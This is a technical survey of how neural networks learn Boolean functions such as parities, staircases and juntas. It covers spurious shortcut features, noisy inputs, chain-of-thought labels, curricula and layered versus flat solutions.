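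Qiu and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden neurons on fresh examples, using two pairs of functions with μ = 10%. The first pair was the ten-bit parity and its four-bit shortcut. The second was a 14-bit staircase and a 7-bit staircase, each turned into a yes-or-no function by taking the sign of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … . They measured how well each network's answers on uniformly random inputs correlated with the intended function and with the shortcut.

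With parities, the network first matched the shortcut almost completely, and its correlation with the intended function rose only later. With staircases, it learned the small terms of both functions before the larger ones, so there was no separate shortcut phase. This is roughly what the leap predicts, since both staircase functions have small terms that are easy to learn first, whereas a ten-bit parity has none.

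The shortcut also delayed learning of the intended function. The number of passes the network needed to reach a correlation of 0.95 with the intended function changed little until the minority fraction fell to about 20%, and then rose steeply. Simple shortcuts caused longer delays than complex ones, but even a shortcut nearly as complex as the intended function slowed training. At μ = 1%, the network still eventually fitted the intended function perfectly. The delay could become permanent when the network trained on a fixed dataset instead of fresh examples. When Qiu and colleagues trained on 20,000 examples of a parity task, many runs finished with a low correlation with the intended function.

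### Where the delay comes from

The networks were trained with the logistic loss, a standard loss for classification. Under this loss, each example's influence on the weights is proportional to the probability the network assigns to the wrong label. At the start of training, that probability is 1/2 for every example.

Suppose part of the network then learns the shortcut as well as possible. Its best output is log((1 − μ)/μ) times the shortcut's answer, which assigns probability 1 − μ to that answer. Each majority example now contributes to the gradient with weight μ, and each minority example with weight 1 − μ. Since the majority makes up a share 1 − μ of the examples and the minority a share μ, both groups contribute the same total weight, μ(1 − μ).

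The gradients from the two groups cancel on the shortcut's own weights, so the shortcut stops growing. On weights that could serve the intended function, the gradients point in the same direction and add up to 2μ(1 − μ). They would add up to 1/2 without the shortcut, so the shortcut reduces the gradient towards the intended function to 4μ(1 − μ) times what it would otherwise be.

| Minority fraction μ | Best output from the shortcut alone | Gradient towards the intended function, relative to no shortcut |
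|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 40% | 0.41 | 0.96 |
| 20% | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 2.20 | 0.36 |
| 1% | 4.60 | 0.04 |

The factor barely changes between 50% and 40% and then falls quickly, much like the measured delays. It also explains why simple shortcuts do more harm, because the network learns them sooner and spends more of its training with the weaker gradient. The calculation is idealised. It assumes that the network has finished learning the shortcut and that the rest of the network still outputs almost nothing, and neither assumption holds for long with staircases.

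### Separate neurons and a shortcut that stays

Qiu and colleagues examined individual weights and found that the hidden neurons had split into two groups. Some neurons developed large weights on the shortcut's bits early and kept them. The neurons that later learned the intended function had not taken part in the early rise. The same split appeared in a four-layer network, where neurons in one layer drew mainly on neurons of the same kind in the layer below.

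A neuron that has specialised in the shortcut has difficulty learning the intended function instead. If its weight on each shortcut bit is larger than all its weights on the intended function's bits combined, flipping the intended function's bits does not switch the neuron on or off. In the paper's idealised setting, the gradient on its weights for those bits is then exactly zero. A small network might also have too few other neurons left to learn the intended function.

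Image classifiers showed a similar separation. Qiu and colleagues refitted the last layer of a trained network twice on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background usually matches the type of bird. The fit that predicted the bird relied on 135 neurons and the fit that predicted the background relied on 72, with only six in common.

At a minority fraction of 10%, learning the intended function did not remove the shortcut. Refitting the last layer could still recover the shortcut's answer after long training, even when the loss penalized large weights. At 40%, the shortcut faded as the network learned the intended function.

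The loss itself explains why. Suppose the network's output is A times the intended function plus B times the shortcut. The output in favour of the correct label is then A + B on majority examples and A − B on minority examples, and the average loss is

(1 − μ) log(1 + e^−(A+B)) + μ log(1 + e^−(A−B))

When A is zero, the best B is log((1 − μ)/μ), as before. As A grows, the best B falls towards half that value. (Qiu and colleagues give the limit as zero, but minimising their formula at a fixed, large A gives half.) B stays above zero because majority examples are more common, so extra confidence on them lowers the average loss. For μ = 10% and A = 5, the best B is about 1.1. The network then gets every input right, but assigns the wrong label a probability of 0.2% on majority examples and 2% on minority ones. The shortcut doesn't affect its final answers, but its raw output still has a coefficient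 of 1.1 on the shortcut's parity.

### What this means for removing shortcuts

Last-layer retraining freezes the rest of the network and refits only the final weights, usually on balanced data (μ = 50%). The best B is then zero, and because the shortcut has its own neurons, refitting can reduce their weights without damaging the other neurons. In the parity task, the average final-layer weight was 1.53 for neurons serving the intended function and 0.97 for those serving the shortcut. Retraining on balanced data reduced these averages to 0.57 and 0.01, while retraining on the original data with a strong penalty on the weights reduced them to 0.57 and 0.16.

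Other methods try to find the minority examples without anyone labelling them. Just Train Twice trains a network briefly, collects the examples it gets wrong, and gives these extra weight when training a second network. SPARE sorts examples into groups using the outputs of an early network. Both rely on the early network having learned little besides the shortcut, so that its errors are exactly the minority examples. Qiu and colleagues found that both methods worked on the four-bit and ten-bit parities, where this condition holds.

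When the two staircases are similar in size, the early network has learned parts of both functions, so its errors come from both groups. Qiu and colleagues tested a 14-bit staircase with a 10-bit shortcut, 60,000 examples and μ = 10%. They measured the overlap between the inferred and the true minority by dividing the number of examples in both by the number in either. The overlap stayed below 0.5 no matter when they stopped training the first network. A second network, trained with extra weight on the inferred group, reached only 0.42 accuracy on its worst group.

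Last-layer retraining did better on this task, raising the correlation with the intended function from 0.56 to 0.62, but a network trained from scratch on balanced data reached 0.76. Retraining the last layer can only reweight features the network has already learned, and here the shortcut had apparently kept the network from learning part of the intended function.

### XOR with one correlated bit

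Qiu and colleagues proved their results for separate stages of training, with assumptions about how each stage begins. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, followed a simpler case from random starting weights to the end of training. The input has d bits, the label is −x₁x₂, and x₃ equals the label except on a minority fraction μ of the examples. (μ is λ in their paper, so a small λ means a strong shortcut.) SGD trains a two-layer ReLU network, updating both layers together on fresh batches.

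Margalit Glasgow had already proved that when only XOR is informative, such a network learns it from about d examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, in about log(d)/η steps, where η is the learning rate. LaBonte and Muthukumar asked what the network has learned after that many steps if x₃ is also informative. For each neuron, they tracked its weight on x₃, its output weight a, and the signal, their term for the part of its weights on x₁ and x₂ that helps compute XOR.

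Training begins with a very short phase of sign alignment. A neuron supports the shortcut only if its weight on x₃ has the same sign as a, and at random starting weights about half the neurons do not meet this condition. The gradient pushes the weight on x₃ towards the sign of a with strength proportional to |a|(1/2 − μ). This weight starts about √d times smaller than a, so it soon crosses zero if the signs differ. After about √(log(d)/d)/η steps, every neuron is aligned.

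The shortcut then grows exponentially. If θ is the size of the starting weights, each step adds η(|w₃| + θ), up to a constant factor, to the weight w₃ on x₃, so a larger weight grows faster. The signal can grow exponentially too, but the term that starts its growth is about √d times smaller because neither x₁ nor x₂ correlates with the label by itself. The shortcut leads because of this difference in starting terms; it is not yet holding the signal back. After about log log(d)/η steps, the shortcut outweighs everything else and the network outputs x₃ on almost every input.

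During the remaining phase, which is most of training, the shortcut suppresses the signal in two ways. First, the network now fits the majority examples well, so their gradients shrink exponentially as its confidence grows. The minority examples still have large gradients, but there are too few to matter. Second, a ReLU neuron contributes to XOR only if changes in x₁ and x₂ can switch it on or off, and a large weight on x₃ keeps nearly every input far from the switching point.

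Let γ be the average size of the network's output. The shortcut's growth per step is now roughly

η w₃ (1 − μ − 1/(1 + e^−γ))

This is positive until γ reaches log((1 − μ)/μ), the same level at which the shortcut stopped growing in Qiu and colleagues' calculation. Over the training period, γ reaches about log log(d), so the shortcut grows throughout if μ is much smaller than 1/log(d), as the theorem assumes. Only the last phase needs this condition, since the first two occur at any constant μ below 1/2.

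The theorem states that, with probability close to 1, the network's accuracy at the end of this period is at least 1 − d^−C on majority inputs and at most d^−C on minority inputs, for some large constant C. The network is therefore wrong on nearly every minority input, although by then it would have learned XOR if x₃ had been uninformative. When the starting weights are very small, the theorem requires much larger batches, so the result holds even with far more training data than XOR alone needs. The theorem also requires conditions on the learning rate and the number of neurons.

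### Why a 1% minority can still be enough

The theorem is compatible with the finding that networks eventually learned the intended function at μ = 1%, because the two results concern different conditions. The theorem assumes that μ shrinks towards zero as the number of bits grows, and it covers only about the first log(d)/η training steps. Qiu and colleagues kept μ and the number of bits fixed and trained until the network succeeded. The theorem's condition also gives no exact cutoff for a particular number of bits.

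If μ stays constant, the network's confidence eventually exceeds log((1 − μ)/μ), and the minority examples start to contribute more to the gradient than the majority. The shortcut's weights then shrink, which weakens the suppression of the signal. LaBonte and Muthukumar saw this in simulations with 100 bits and ten hidden neurons. With a large enough minority fraction, several neurons other than those carrying the shortcut learned the signal after about 500 steps. The shortcut remained, as in the experiments of Qiu and colleagues. In a run at μ = 10%, the signal was still suppressed when training ended.

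An idealised calculation for a single neuron indicates how long the wait can be. Starting from the shortcut's equilibrium, the signal grows exponentially at the rate

2μ(1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/μ)

Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. If the signal starts at 0.01, it catches up with the shortcut after about 13 units of time when the minority fraction μ is 10%, 59 when it is 1% and 404 when it is 0.1%. The wait is finite for every fixed μ, but grows without limit as μ approaches zero. Nobody has yet proved this for a whole network.

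The length of training therefore matters as much as the presence of counterexamples. A network may fail on nearly every minority example when its training loss is already low, and still learn the intended function if training continues. Training length also matters for last-layer retraining, because in the theorem's regime the signal has hardly grown since the start, so there would probably be little for retraining to amplify. Rebalancing the training data is more direct because it raises μ.

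### When noisy inputs favour the simpler function

In all these experiments the intended function fits every training example, so the shortcut can never have the lower training loss. When the inputs contain errors, it can. In *Trapped by simplicity*, each example starts as a random bit string with a correct label. Each bit then flips with probability p before the network sees the string, while the label stays the same. The aim is to learn a function that is right on clean strings.

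Take the AND of three bits, which is 1 only on the input 111, and let p be 25%. When the network receives 111, the original string was also 111 only if all three bits were unchanged, which has probability 0.75³ ≈ 0.42. The label is therefore more likely to be 0. A label of 1 is even less likely on every other input, so the best answer is always 0.

Over the whole noisy training set, the shortcut, a constant answer, is wrong on 12.5% of the examples, while the intended function, AND, is wrong on 14.5%. More data of the same kind therefore only strengthens the evidence for the shortcut. On clean inputs, AND is always right and the constant is wrong one time in eight. On noisy inputs, the constant becomes more accurate than AND once the flip rate exceeds about 21%, because the chance that none of the three bits flips is then below one half.

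The Fourier-Walsh expansion gives the best predictor for any function. Noise multiplies the coefficient on a k-bit parity by (1 − 2p)ᵏ, just as in the formula for noise stability, and the best answer is the sign of the resulting sum. In ±1 notation, AND has a constant term of 3/4, and every other coefficient is 1/4 or −1/4. At p = 25% and the input 111, the sum is

0.75 − 0.375 − 0.1875 − 0.03125 = 0.156

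which is positive and so stands for 0. Without noise the same sum is −1. The constant term survives because noise shrinks only the others.

This operation preserves the sign of a parity, because a parity has only one term, and it leaves the majority of an odd number of bits unchanged. For these functions, the best answer on noisy inputs is the intended one, so results on them make learning from noisy inputs look easier than it usually is. Transformers did learn these functions. When trained on 2,000 noisy examples of a majority of five bits out of 20 or 40, the median transformer did better than the best of 300 LSTMs at moderate noise levels.

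For a typical random function of n bits, where n is large, the best predictor from noisy inputs is much simpler than the function itself. At a flip rate of 25%, the predictor's sensitivity is about 0.30n on average, compared with n/2 for the function. The paper reports tests on 3,200 random juntas with ten input bits and flip rates of up to 30%. Transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy inputs and overfitted little, but they usually failed on clean inputs. They learned the intended function only when it was nearly as accurate as the best predictor on noisy inputs and its sensitivity was nearly as low.

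### A trap for transformers

The results on juntas could come from a bias toward simplicity or from training loss alone. The simpler function usually had a lower training loss, so a network with no bias toward simplicity would have learned it too. *Trapped by simplicity* therefore includes a function chosen to make the difference in loss very small. This function returns 1 when exactly three or four of its eight relevant bits are 1, and the flip rate is 20%.

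When a noisy input has two 1s among the eight bits, there is a 51.8% chance that the clean string had three or four. The best predictor on noisy inputs therefore returns 1 for two, three or four 1s, while the intended function returns 1 only for three or four. The two functions differ on 28 of the 256 settings of the eight bits. On noisy inputs, the predictor has an error of 37.6%, against 38.0% for the intended function. Their sensitivities are further apart, at 2.6 for the predictor and 3.5 for the intended function.

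Transformers moved towards the trap. LSTMs also failed, but by memorising the noisy training set. The transformers' bias towards low-sensitivity functions is a plausible reason for their failure, though the trap also has a slightly lower loss.

The paper counteracts this preference by subtracting a multiple of the learned function's estimated sensitivity from the loss. (The abstract describes a penalty on high sensitivity, but the experiments penalise low sensitivity.) Because the two functions differ by only 0.4 percentage points on noisy inputs, a modest reward for sensitivity is enough to make the intended function the better choice. Transformers trained with this term learned the intended function, but only when the term's strength was within a narrow range.

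The method failed when the intended function was the majority of four bits hidden among 30, with ties counting as 1 and a flip rate of 32%. The best predictor on noisy inputs in that case is OR, which returns 1 unless all four bits are 0. OR has an error of 29.8% and majority has an error of 32.0%, a gap more than five times as large as in the trap. Choosing the right strength also requires clean examples or knowledge of the intended function, and someone who has either could train on it directly. The problem appears mainly at high noise levels. For the juntas, the best predictor was usually the intended function when the flip rate was below about 10%.

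### Transformers and perceptrons

A network's architecture also affects how readily it relies on a shortcut. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared small transformers with multilayer perceptrons (ordinary fully connected networks) on data with one or more competing features. A feature's predictivity is the share of examples on which it matches the label (1 − μ for a shortcut), and its availability is how easily a network can learn it. Each feature was a parity of half the bits in its own block of the input, so Paren could lower a feature's availability by lengthening its block.

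On data with a single feature, the transformers did better than the perceptrons when the feature often disagreed with the label. The perceptrons tended to memorise the examples where the two disagreed. With reliable features in long blocks, the perceptrons did better than the transformers and improved more as the dataset grew.

When Paren combined an eight-bit feature that was right 85% of the time with a second feature of varying size and reliability, both perceptrons and transformers learned to use the better one, given at least 80,000 examples. A harder dataset had one feature that was always right and five short ones that were each right 60% of the time. A majority vote of the five is right on about 68% of examples, so it is a shortcut with a minority fraction of 32%. With 8,000 training examples, both architectures fitted almost all of them but generally did not learn the reliable feature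 when its block had ten or more bits. Training on fresh examples at every step improved the perceptrons' results, but the transformers often did worse.

Part of the reason is that varied data slowed the transformers' training. A transformer trained for 10,000 steps on a single reliable feature with an 18-bit block reached 76% accuracy on new inputs when it had 8,000 training examples. With 80,000 examples, it stayed at 50% and could not fit even the training set, but after 100,000 steps it reached 100%. Adding examples that contradict a shortcut may therefore not help a transformer unless it also trains for longer.

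The comparison does not isolate the effect of attention. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as perceptrons of the same nominal width, and Paren trained the transformers with a lower learning rate and more regularisation. Paren chose the sizes so that both architectures would succeed on some features and fail on others, so the trends within each architecture are more informative than the gap between the two.

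## When intermediate steps or ordered data make the intended function learnable

A ten-bit parity is hard to learn because no smaller group of its bits correlates with the label. Designers can supply the missing signal by labelling intermediate results as well as final answers. They can also choose which inputs the network trains on and in what order, though this can create new shortcuts.

### Circuits trained one layer at a time

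Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks*, studied functions computed by a tree of logic gates. Each gate takes two bits and returns one, which becomes an input to the next level. Their network has the same tree shape, with a tiny ReLU network in place of each gate. They trained it one level at a time, starting nearest the input, and froze each level before training the next. Each ReLU network learned to predict the final label from its own two inputs.

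In the circuit (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄), with uniformly random bits in 0/1 notation, the label is always 1 when x₁ and x₂ are both 1. For the other three settings of x₁ and x₂, it is 1 only a quarter of the time. A gate that predicts the label from these two bits therefore learns a high output for the first setting and a low output for the other three, which makes it an AND gate. The gate for x₃ and x₄ learns AND in the same way. The top gate then receives two values that fully determine the label, and it learns OR.

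The same procedure fails on the parity of four uniformly random bits. The first gate should learn the XOR of x₁ and x₂, but the label is 0 and 1 equally often for every setting of those bits, because the other two bits are random. Training pushes the gate towards the same output in all four cases, so it passes nothing useful to the next level.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz call the missing property local correlation. Every gate and input bit that affects the answer must correlate with the label by more than the imbalance between the two labels. In the AND/OR circuit, the imbalance is 1/8, while the correlation with the label is 5/8 for each AND gate and 3/8 for each input bit. They proved that layer-by-layer training reaches zero error if the condition holds with some margin and the input bits are independent and not nearly constant. Every input can occur under these conditions, so a network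 with zero error is a faithful solution.

A slight bias in the inputs makes parity correlate with its individual bits and with small products of them. If each ±1 bit is +1 with probability 0.6, its average is 0.2. The product x₁x₂ then has a correlation of 0.2² = 0.04 with the four-bit parity, well above the parity's own average of 0.2⁴ = 0.0016. In one experiment, an ordinary two-layer network failed completely to learn a five-bit parity among 128 input bits when the inputs were uniform, but learned it perfectly with this bias. These correlations shrink quickly for larger parities. In a ten-bit parity, each relevant bit has a correlation of only about 0.0000005 with the label. The theorem covers parities of about log n bits.

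The network's wiring also determines which bits to combine, so the network has to learn only what each gate does. It is less clear whether natural data have local correlation. As a first check, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz trained a network on a single 3-by-3 patch from each image in ImageNet, a large photo collection. The correct category was among the network's top five guesses 2.6% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

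### Parity with labelled partial results

One can compute the parity of k bits as a chain of two-bit XORs. If the relevant bits are x₁, …, x_k, set z₁ = x₁ and then

z_t = z_{t−1} x_t

until z_k, which is the answer. Computing z_t directly from the input requires a t-bit parity, but if z_{t−1} is available, it takes only one XOR.

For a 32-bit parity in a 64-bit input, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible sets of bits. If the training data also contain the correct value of every partial result, the learner has to find 31 XORs of two values each. Even for the last XOR, it chooses from 94 values (the 64 input bits and 30 earlier results), which gives 4,371 possible pairs. Labelling the partial results therefore replaces a leap of 32 bits with 31 leaps of at most two.

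Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that this works for a simplified one-layer transformer. In chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate results and uses them as input for later steps. Their version arranges the XORs as a tree, combining pairs of bits first, then pairs of results. For each XOR, attention averages two earlier values, and a fixed function converts the average into their product. The function returns +1 if the average is +1 or −1, which means the values are equal, and −1 if the average is 0, which means they differ. The model therefore only has to learn which two positions to attend to for each XOR.

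Attention is initially spread evenly over all earlier positions, so the gradient contains averages of a labelled partial result multiplied by two earlier values. This product is always 1 for the two values that produce the result and averages to zero for any other pair, apart from a sampling error of about 1/√n with n examples. The correct pairs can be distinguished from the others once n is somewhat larger than d², where d is the number of input bits. A single large gradient step can then find all the XORs.

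This requires teacher forcing, which means that each step receives the correct earlier results during training instead of the model's own. Otherwise, early mistakes corrupt the later steps. Kim and Suzuki also found a way to train without it, using extra unlabelled strings. An untrained XOR averages over so many positions that its output is close to −1 on every string. A filter detects this and blanks the later steps until the earlier ones work. The levels then train in order, and learning the whole parity takes log₂ k updates.

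The experiments tested whether a model could learn the parity of 32 bits in a 64-bit input from 100,000 examples. Training on final answers alone failed, while teacher forcing and the filter both succeeded. With labelled partial results but neither teacher forcing nor the filter, the model improved on the early XORs but never predicted the final answer better than chance. The proven gap is smaller than the experiments suggest. With around d¹¹⁺ᵋ examples, the paper proves only that training without intermediate labels takes more than about d^(ε/4) steps, and its proof of an exponential gap requires exponentially many examples.

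Writing intermediate labels for a parity requires already knowing which bits matter, so the labels reveal much of the solution and the network is learning a known procedure. Supplying these labels is realistic for arithmetic, where people can write out the steps, but much less so for recognising cows.

### Removing the written steps

A model trained this way must still write out its partial results whenever it answers. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can later learn to answer directly. They first trained a transformer on the whole chain z₁, …, z_k, then removed the partial results one at a time from the beginning. Once z₁ is removed, the model has to produce z₂ directly from the input, then z₃, and so on.

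Their theorem concerns a one-layer transformer that adds up selected 0/1 input bits and applies a fixed zigzag function, which returns 0 for even sums and 1 for odd ones. If the model already computes z_{t−1} directly and the target changes to z_t, it makes mistakes only when the next relevant bit is 1, so the errors show which bit is missing from the sum. The final model computes its answer directly from the input bits, but training could reach it only through the intermediate targets. With about d³ fresh examples per phase, ignoring logarithmic factors, the final model is correct on all 2ᵈ inputs.

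This exactness depends on the zigzag function, which the designers built in. Ordinary transformers have to learn that part themselves. Tsilivis and colleagues also trained these to add up a sequence of 15 to 25 numbers and give the remainder after dividing by n. Direct training failed. Models that wrote out every running total succeeded both on ordinary inputs and on inputs whose totals followed a different distribution. Models that had learned to work without writing out the steps often exceeded 95% accuracy on ordinary inputs, but did so far less often on the shifted ones. In the two runs shown in detail, accuracy on shifted inputs fell as the models wrote out fewer steps. Many of these models had therefore learned shortcuts, even though they began with a procedure that worked on both kinds of input.

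This may be because the model must learn to combine many numbers in one operation instead of two at a time. The model does not seem to carry out the steps in successive layers, since wider models internalized them more reliably than deeper ones with the same number of parameters. Prime values of n were also harder, and models had more trouble with 11 and 13 than with 14, 15 and 16. A model can work out a remainder modulo 15 from the remainders modulo 3 and 5, but it cannot split 13 this way.

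A similar method worked for fully connected networks learning the parity of 12 bits in a 25-bit input, even with 10% of the labels wrong. The experimenters supplied the partial results as extra inputs, then replaced them with zeros in stages. Mixing examples from all the stages also worked, so a strict order was unnecessary.

### Composition by doubling

A single layer can compute a parity once training has found the relevant bits. In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) studied a task believed to need more layers as it gets longer. The network follows a path through N items for k rounds. In each round, it applies a hidden permutation, which it must learn from training, and then another permutation given in the input. They compare this to working out which day John plays, given that John plays quarterback and that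 the football game is on Sunday. The answer requires knowing that quarterbacks play football, which the prompt doesn't state.

A statistical-query learner trained only on full k-round paths provably needs either a number of queries or a precision that grows exponentially with k, even though about kN log N examples contain enough information to identify all the hidden permutations. The difficulty resembles that of parity, because partial solutions do not correlate with the final answer.

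A transformer can nevertheless represent the solution in 1 + log₂ k layers. It has one position for every combination of a round i and an item j, and each layer doubles the length of path that a position has worked out. For eight rounds, it works as follows:

| Layer | What the position for round i, item j looks up | Rounds completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Where round i sends item j | 1 |
| 2 | Where round i + 1 sends that result | 2 |
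| 3 | Where rounds i + 2 and i + 3 send that result | 4 |
| 4 | Where rounds i + 4 to i + 7 send that result | 8 |

From the second layer on, each lookup takes one step, because the previous layer has already computed the path segment that it needs.

The training curriculum follows the same pattern, with paths of one round, then two, then four. At each stage, one new layer has to learn to join two segments that the layer below already provides. Wang and colleagues proved that about k⁴N⁶ examples are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors, and that the trained network is then correct on every input. In their experiment, a five-layer network learned 16 rounds with five items.

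Training on all these lengths at once has the same guarantee. An untrained layer attends evenly to every position, so its output contains no useful signal and the layers above it get almost no gradient. The layers therefore learn in the right order even when the data is unsorted.

The theorems assume a network whose fixed connections match the doubling construction. But the easy examples also helped a standard transformer. It learned four-round paths from a mixture of 100,000 examples with one, two and four rounds, and failed when trained on four-round paths alone.

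### Biased inputs

Designers who cannot label intermediate steps may still be able to choose the training inputs. Medvedev, Attias and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning*, study cases where changing the training distribution makes a hard function easier to learn. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) proves that a class of Boolean functions can be learnable from some training distribution that differs from the test distribution, but not when the two match.

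For parity, biased bits help because they create a staircase. Let each bit have average μ, and write xᵢ = μ + uᵢ, so that uᵢ averages to zero. Then

x₁x₂x₃ = μ³ + μ²(u₁ + u₂ + u₃) + μ(u₁u₂ + u₁u₃ + u₂u₃) + u₁u₂u₃

The single-bit terms reveal the relevant bits one at a time, so the leap falls from 3 to 1.

Larger parities need a stronger bias. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, experimented with 20-bit parities hidden among 100 bits. The label's covariance with a relevant bit is μ^(k−1)(1 − μ²), and its covariance with an irrelevant bit is zero. For a 20-bit parity, the covariance with a relevant bit is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ if each bit is +1 with probability 0.6. If that probability is 39/40, the covariance is 0.037, which is easy to detect.

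But such a strong bias also makes room for a shortcut. At 39/40, about 91% of the inputs have at most one −1 among the 20 relevant bits. On all of those inputs, the parity equals

x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₀ − 19

A typical uniform input has ten −1s among the relevant bits, so its parity is +1, but the sum formula gives −19. The formula is also wrong on the remaining 9% of training inputs, but most of these have only two or three relevant −1s, so a polynomial of slightly higher degree can fit them too. Cornacchia and Mossel found that fully connected networks trained on strongly biased inputs reached zero training loss but still made substantial errors on uniform inputs.

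They therefore added a second stage with uniform inputs. By then the network has found the relevant bits and only needs to learn how to combine them. They proved that a two-layer network trained this way can learn parities of any even size in polynomial time, with an exponent that doesn't grow with the size of the parity. The biased stage makes learning feasible, but the network may keep the shortcut unless the final stage covers the full domain.

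Training on easy inputs before hard ones helps only if the two share relevant bits. Cornacchia and Mossel constructed functions that equal one parity when the input has few +1s and a different parity when it has many. Training first on inputs with few +1s finds bits that are useless for inputs with many. They proved that, for any fixed number of stages, the curriculum fails on some function of this type. They conjecture that gradually changing how often input bits are +1 would help.

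### Widening the inputs in stages

In their work on unseen domains, Abbe and colleagues use a degree curriculum with many stages. It starts with a low limit on how many input bits can equal −1 and raises that limit whenever the training loss falls below a threshold. When the limit is r, a function of degree at most r fits all the allowed inputs, which is also how they explain why networks fail to generalize parity to longer inputs. Raising the limit by one forces the network to add terms of the next degree, much as in learning a staircase.

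Each stage leaves the network with a shortcut that fails on inputs added in the next stage. For the parity of all the bits, the exact low-degree fit at limit r has the wrong sign on every input with r + 1 bits equal to −1. Trained networks may not match that fit closely, but one that did would have to change its solution when the limit rose. But if training stopped before the limit reached the full input length, the network would keep its last shortcut.

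In experiments on parities of 16 and 30 bits, the curriculum reduced the number of examples that a fully connected network needed. On the 30-bit task, the network learned the parity with the curriculum but failed without it, even with 100,000 examples. The early stages are limited because the method selects from an existing dataset. A uniform sample of 20,000 30-bit strings would contain only about three with five or fewer −1s. Abbe and colleagues expect better results when designers can choose which inputs to label.

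In principle, the order of training examples alone can affect how quickly a network learns. In *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) considered a dataset of mostly uniform inputs with a small fraction of strongly biased ones. In random order, the uniform examples obscure the signal from the biased ones. If the biased examples come first, a two-layer network learns a parity of fixed size in about d steps. They proved that without this ordering, noisy SGD on a network of similar size can need about d² steps.

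That proof applies only under extreme conditions. With 100 input bits, a gap of that size requires roughly one biased example in 100 million and batches of around 10¹⁶ examples. The experiments showed an advantage in a broader range of settings, so they are better evidence that ordering matters in practice.

### Data from a random walk

Consecutive examples can also provide a signal without restricting the inputs. In *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations*, Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2026) generated data by starting from a uniformly random string and at each step either flipping one random bit or leaving the string unchanged. The target is a junta, meaning it depends on only a few bits. If the label changes after a flip, the flipped bit must be relevant. For a parity, recording which flips change the label is enough to find all k relevant bits after about d log k steps.

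To let a network use the order of the examples, a modified loss trains it to match the change in the label between consecutive examples as well as the label itself. For a parity of two or more bits, the product of the change in the label and the change in a relevant bit still averages to zero, because it is positive as often as negative. The square of this product has a positive average for relevant bits but is always zero for irrelevant ones, and the gradient of the modified loss reflects this difference.

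They proved that a two-layer ReLU network can then learn any junta of fixed size from a number of examples roughly proportional to d, provided every relevant bit has enough influence. The hidden constants can be enormous, because the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of relevant bits and as 1/ε¹⁸, where ε controls the chance of failure. Each string on the walk is uniformly random by itself, so the training distribution, unlike a biased one, does not effectively exclude any part of the domain. The theorem therefore measures error on uniform inputs.

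The benefit depends on comparing neighbouring examples. Cornacchia and colleagues also proved that noisy gradient descent with large batches and an ordinary loss, such as squared error, faces much the same obstacle on examples from the walk as on independent examples. Their experiments suggest that training with small batches can sometimes benefit from the walk even with squared error.

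## Same outputs, different internal computation

A flat solution, which goes straight from input to answer, can compute the same function as a layered one, which works through intermediate quantities. Training that only compares outputs with labels does not directly favour either, so if it tends to produce layered solutions, that bias must come from the network or the training algorithm.

Zhang and colleagues proposed that a preference for low degree could have this effect. In their model, d hidden bits determine a string of at least d observed bits. Every setting of the hidden bits can occur, and no two settings produce the same string. The network sees only the observed string and the correct answers to one or more tasks. They asked when the network will compute the hidden bits as a step toward its answers.

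### The cost of a single task

A realization of a task is a function, or a chain of functions, that produces the right answers. Its realization degree is the sum of the degrees of the functions in the chain. For a function with several outputs, the sum includes the degree of each output. Zhang and colleagues assume that training finds the realization with the lowest realization degree.

Suppose the input has nine observed bits and every string is possible. Three of the hidden bits are

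z₁ = x₁x₂x₃, z₂ = x₄x₅x₆, z₃ = x₇x₈x₉

and the other six are simply x₁, x₂, x₄, x₅, x₇ and x₈. The task is to compute the majority of z₁, z₂ and z₃. The formula for majority contains z₁z₂z₃, which is the product of all nine observed bits, so the flat solution has degree 9. Given the hidden bits, the task has degree 3. The difference of 6 is the task's conditional degree, the number of degrees it saves once the hidden bits are available. But computing the hidden bits costs 3 for each product and 1 for each copied bit, or 15 in all. The layered solution therefore costs 18, twice as much as the flat one.

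Zhang and colleagues proved that for a single task, the lowest-degree flat solution never has a higher total degree than a layered one. Each term of the function that uses the hidden bits is a product of distinct hidden bits, so substituting the hidden bits' formulas into that function gives a flat solution whose degree is at most the sum of the hidden bits' degrees. The layered solution's total degree already includes that sum, because it has to compute the hidden bits. The lowest-degree flat solution has a degree no higher than that of the flat solution produced by substitution.

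### Sharing the cost across tasks

With several tasks, a layered solution computes the hidden bits once and reuses them, while a flat solution computes each task separately at its full degree. If each further task in the example is another degree-3 function of z₁, z₂ and z₃, such as AND, the layered solution has a lower total degree once there are three tasks.

| Number of tasks | Cost of flat solution | Cost of layered solution |
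|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 18 |
| 2 | 18 | 21 |
| 3 | 27 | 24 |
| 10 | 90 | 45 |

The multi-task theorem states that the flat solution's cost exceeds the layered solution's by at least

(sum of the tasks' conditional degrees) − d²

The d² is an upper bound on the degree needed to compute the hidden bits. Since d hidden bits produce only 2ᵈ different strings, any d + 1 observed bits must miss at least one of their 2ᵈ⁺¹ combinations. As with the missing corner of XOR, the parity of those bits can then be replaced with parities of fewer bits. Each of the d hidden bits therefore has a formula of degree at most d.

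With 10 hidden bits, the limit is 100. If the layered solution reduces the degree of every task by 4, the reduction across 25 tasks is exactly 100, so more than 25 tasks are enough to give it the lower total degree. Fewer may also be enough. In the nine-bit example, the theorem guarantees this result with 14 tasks, but three are enough.

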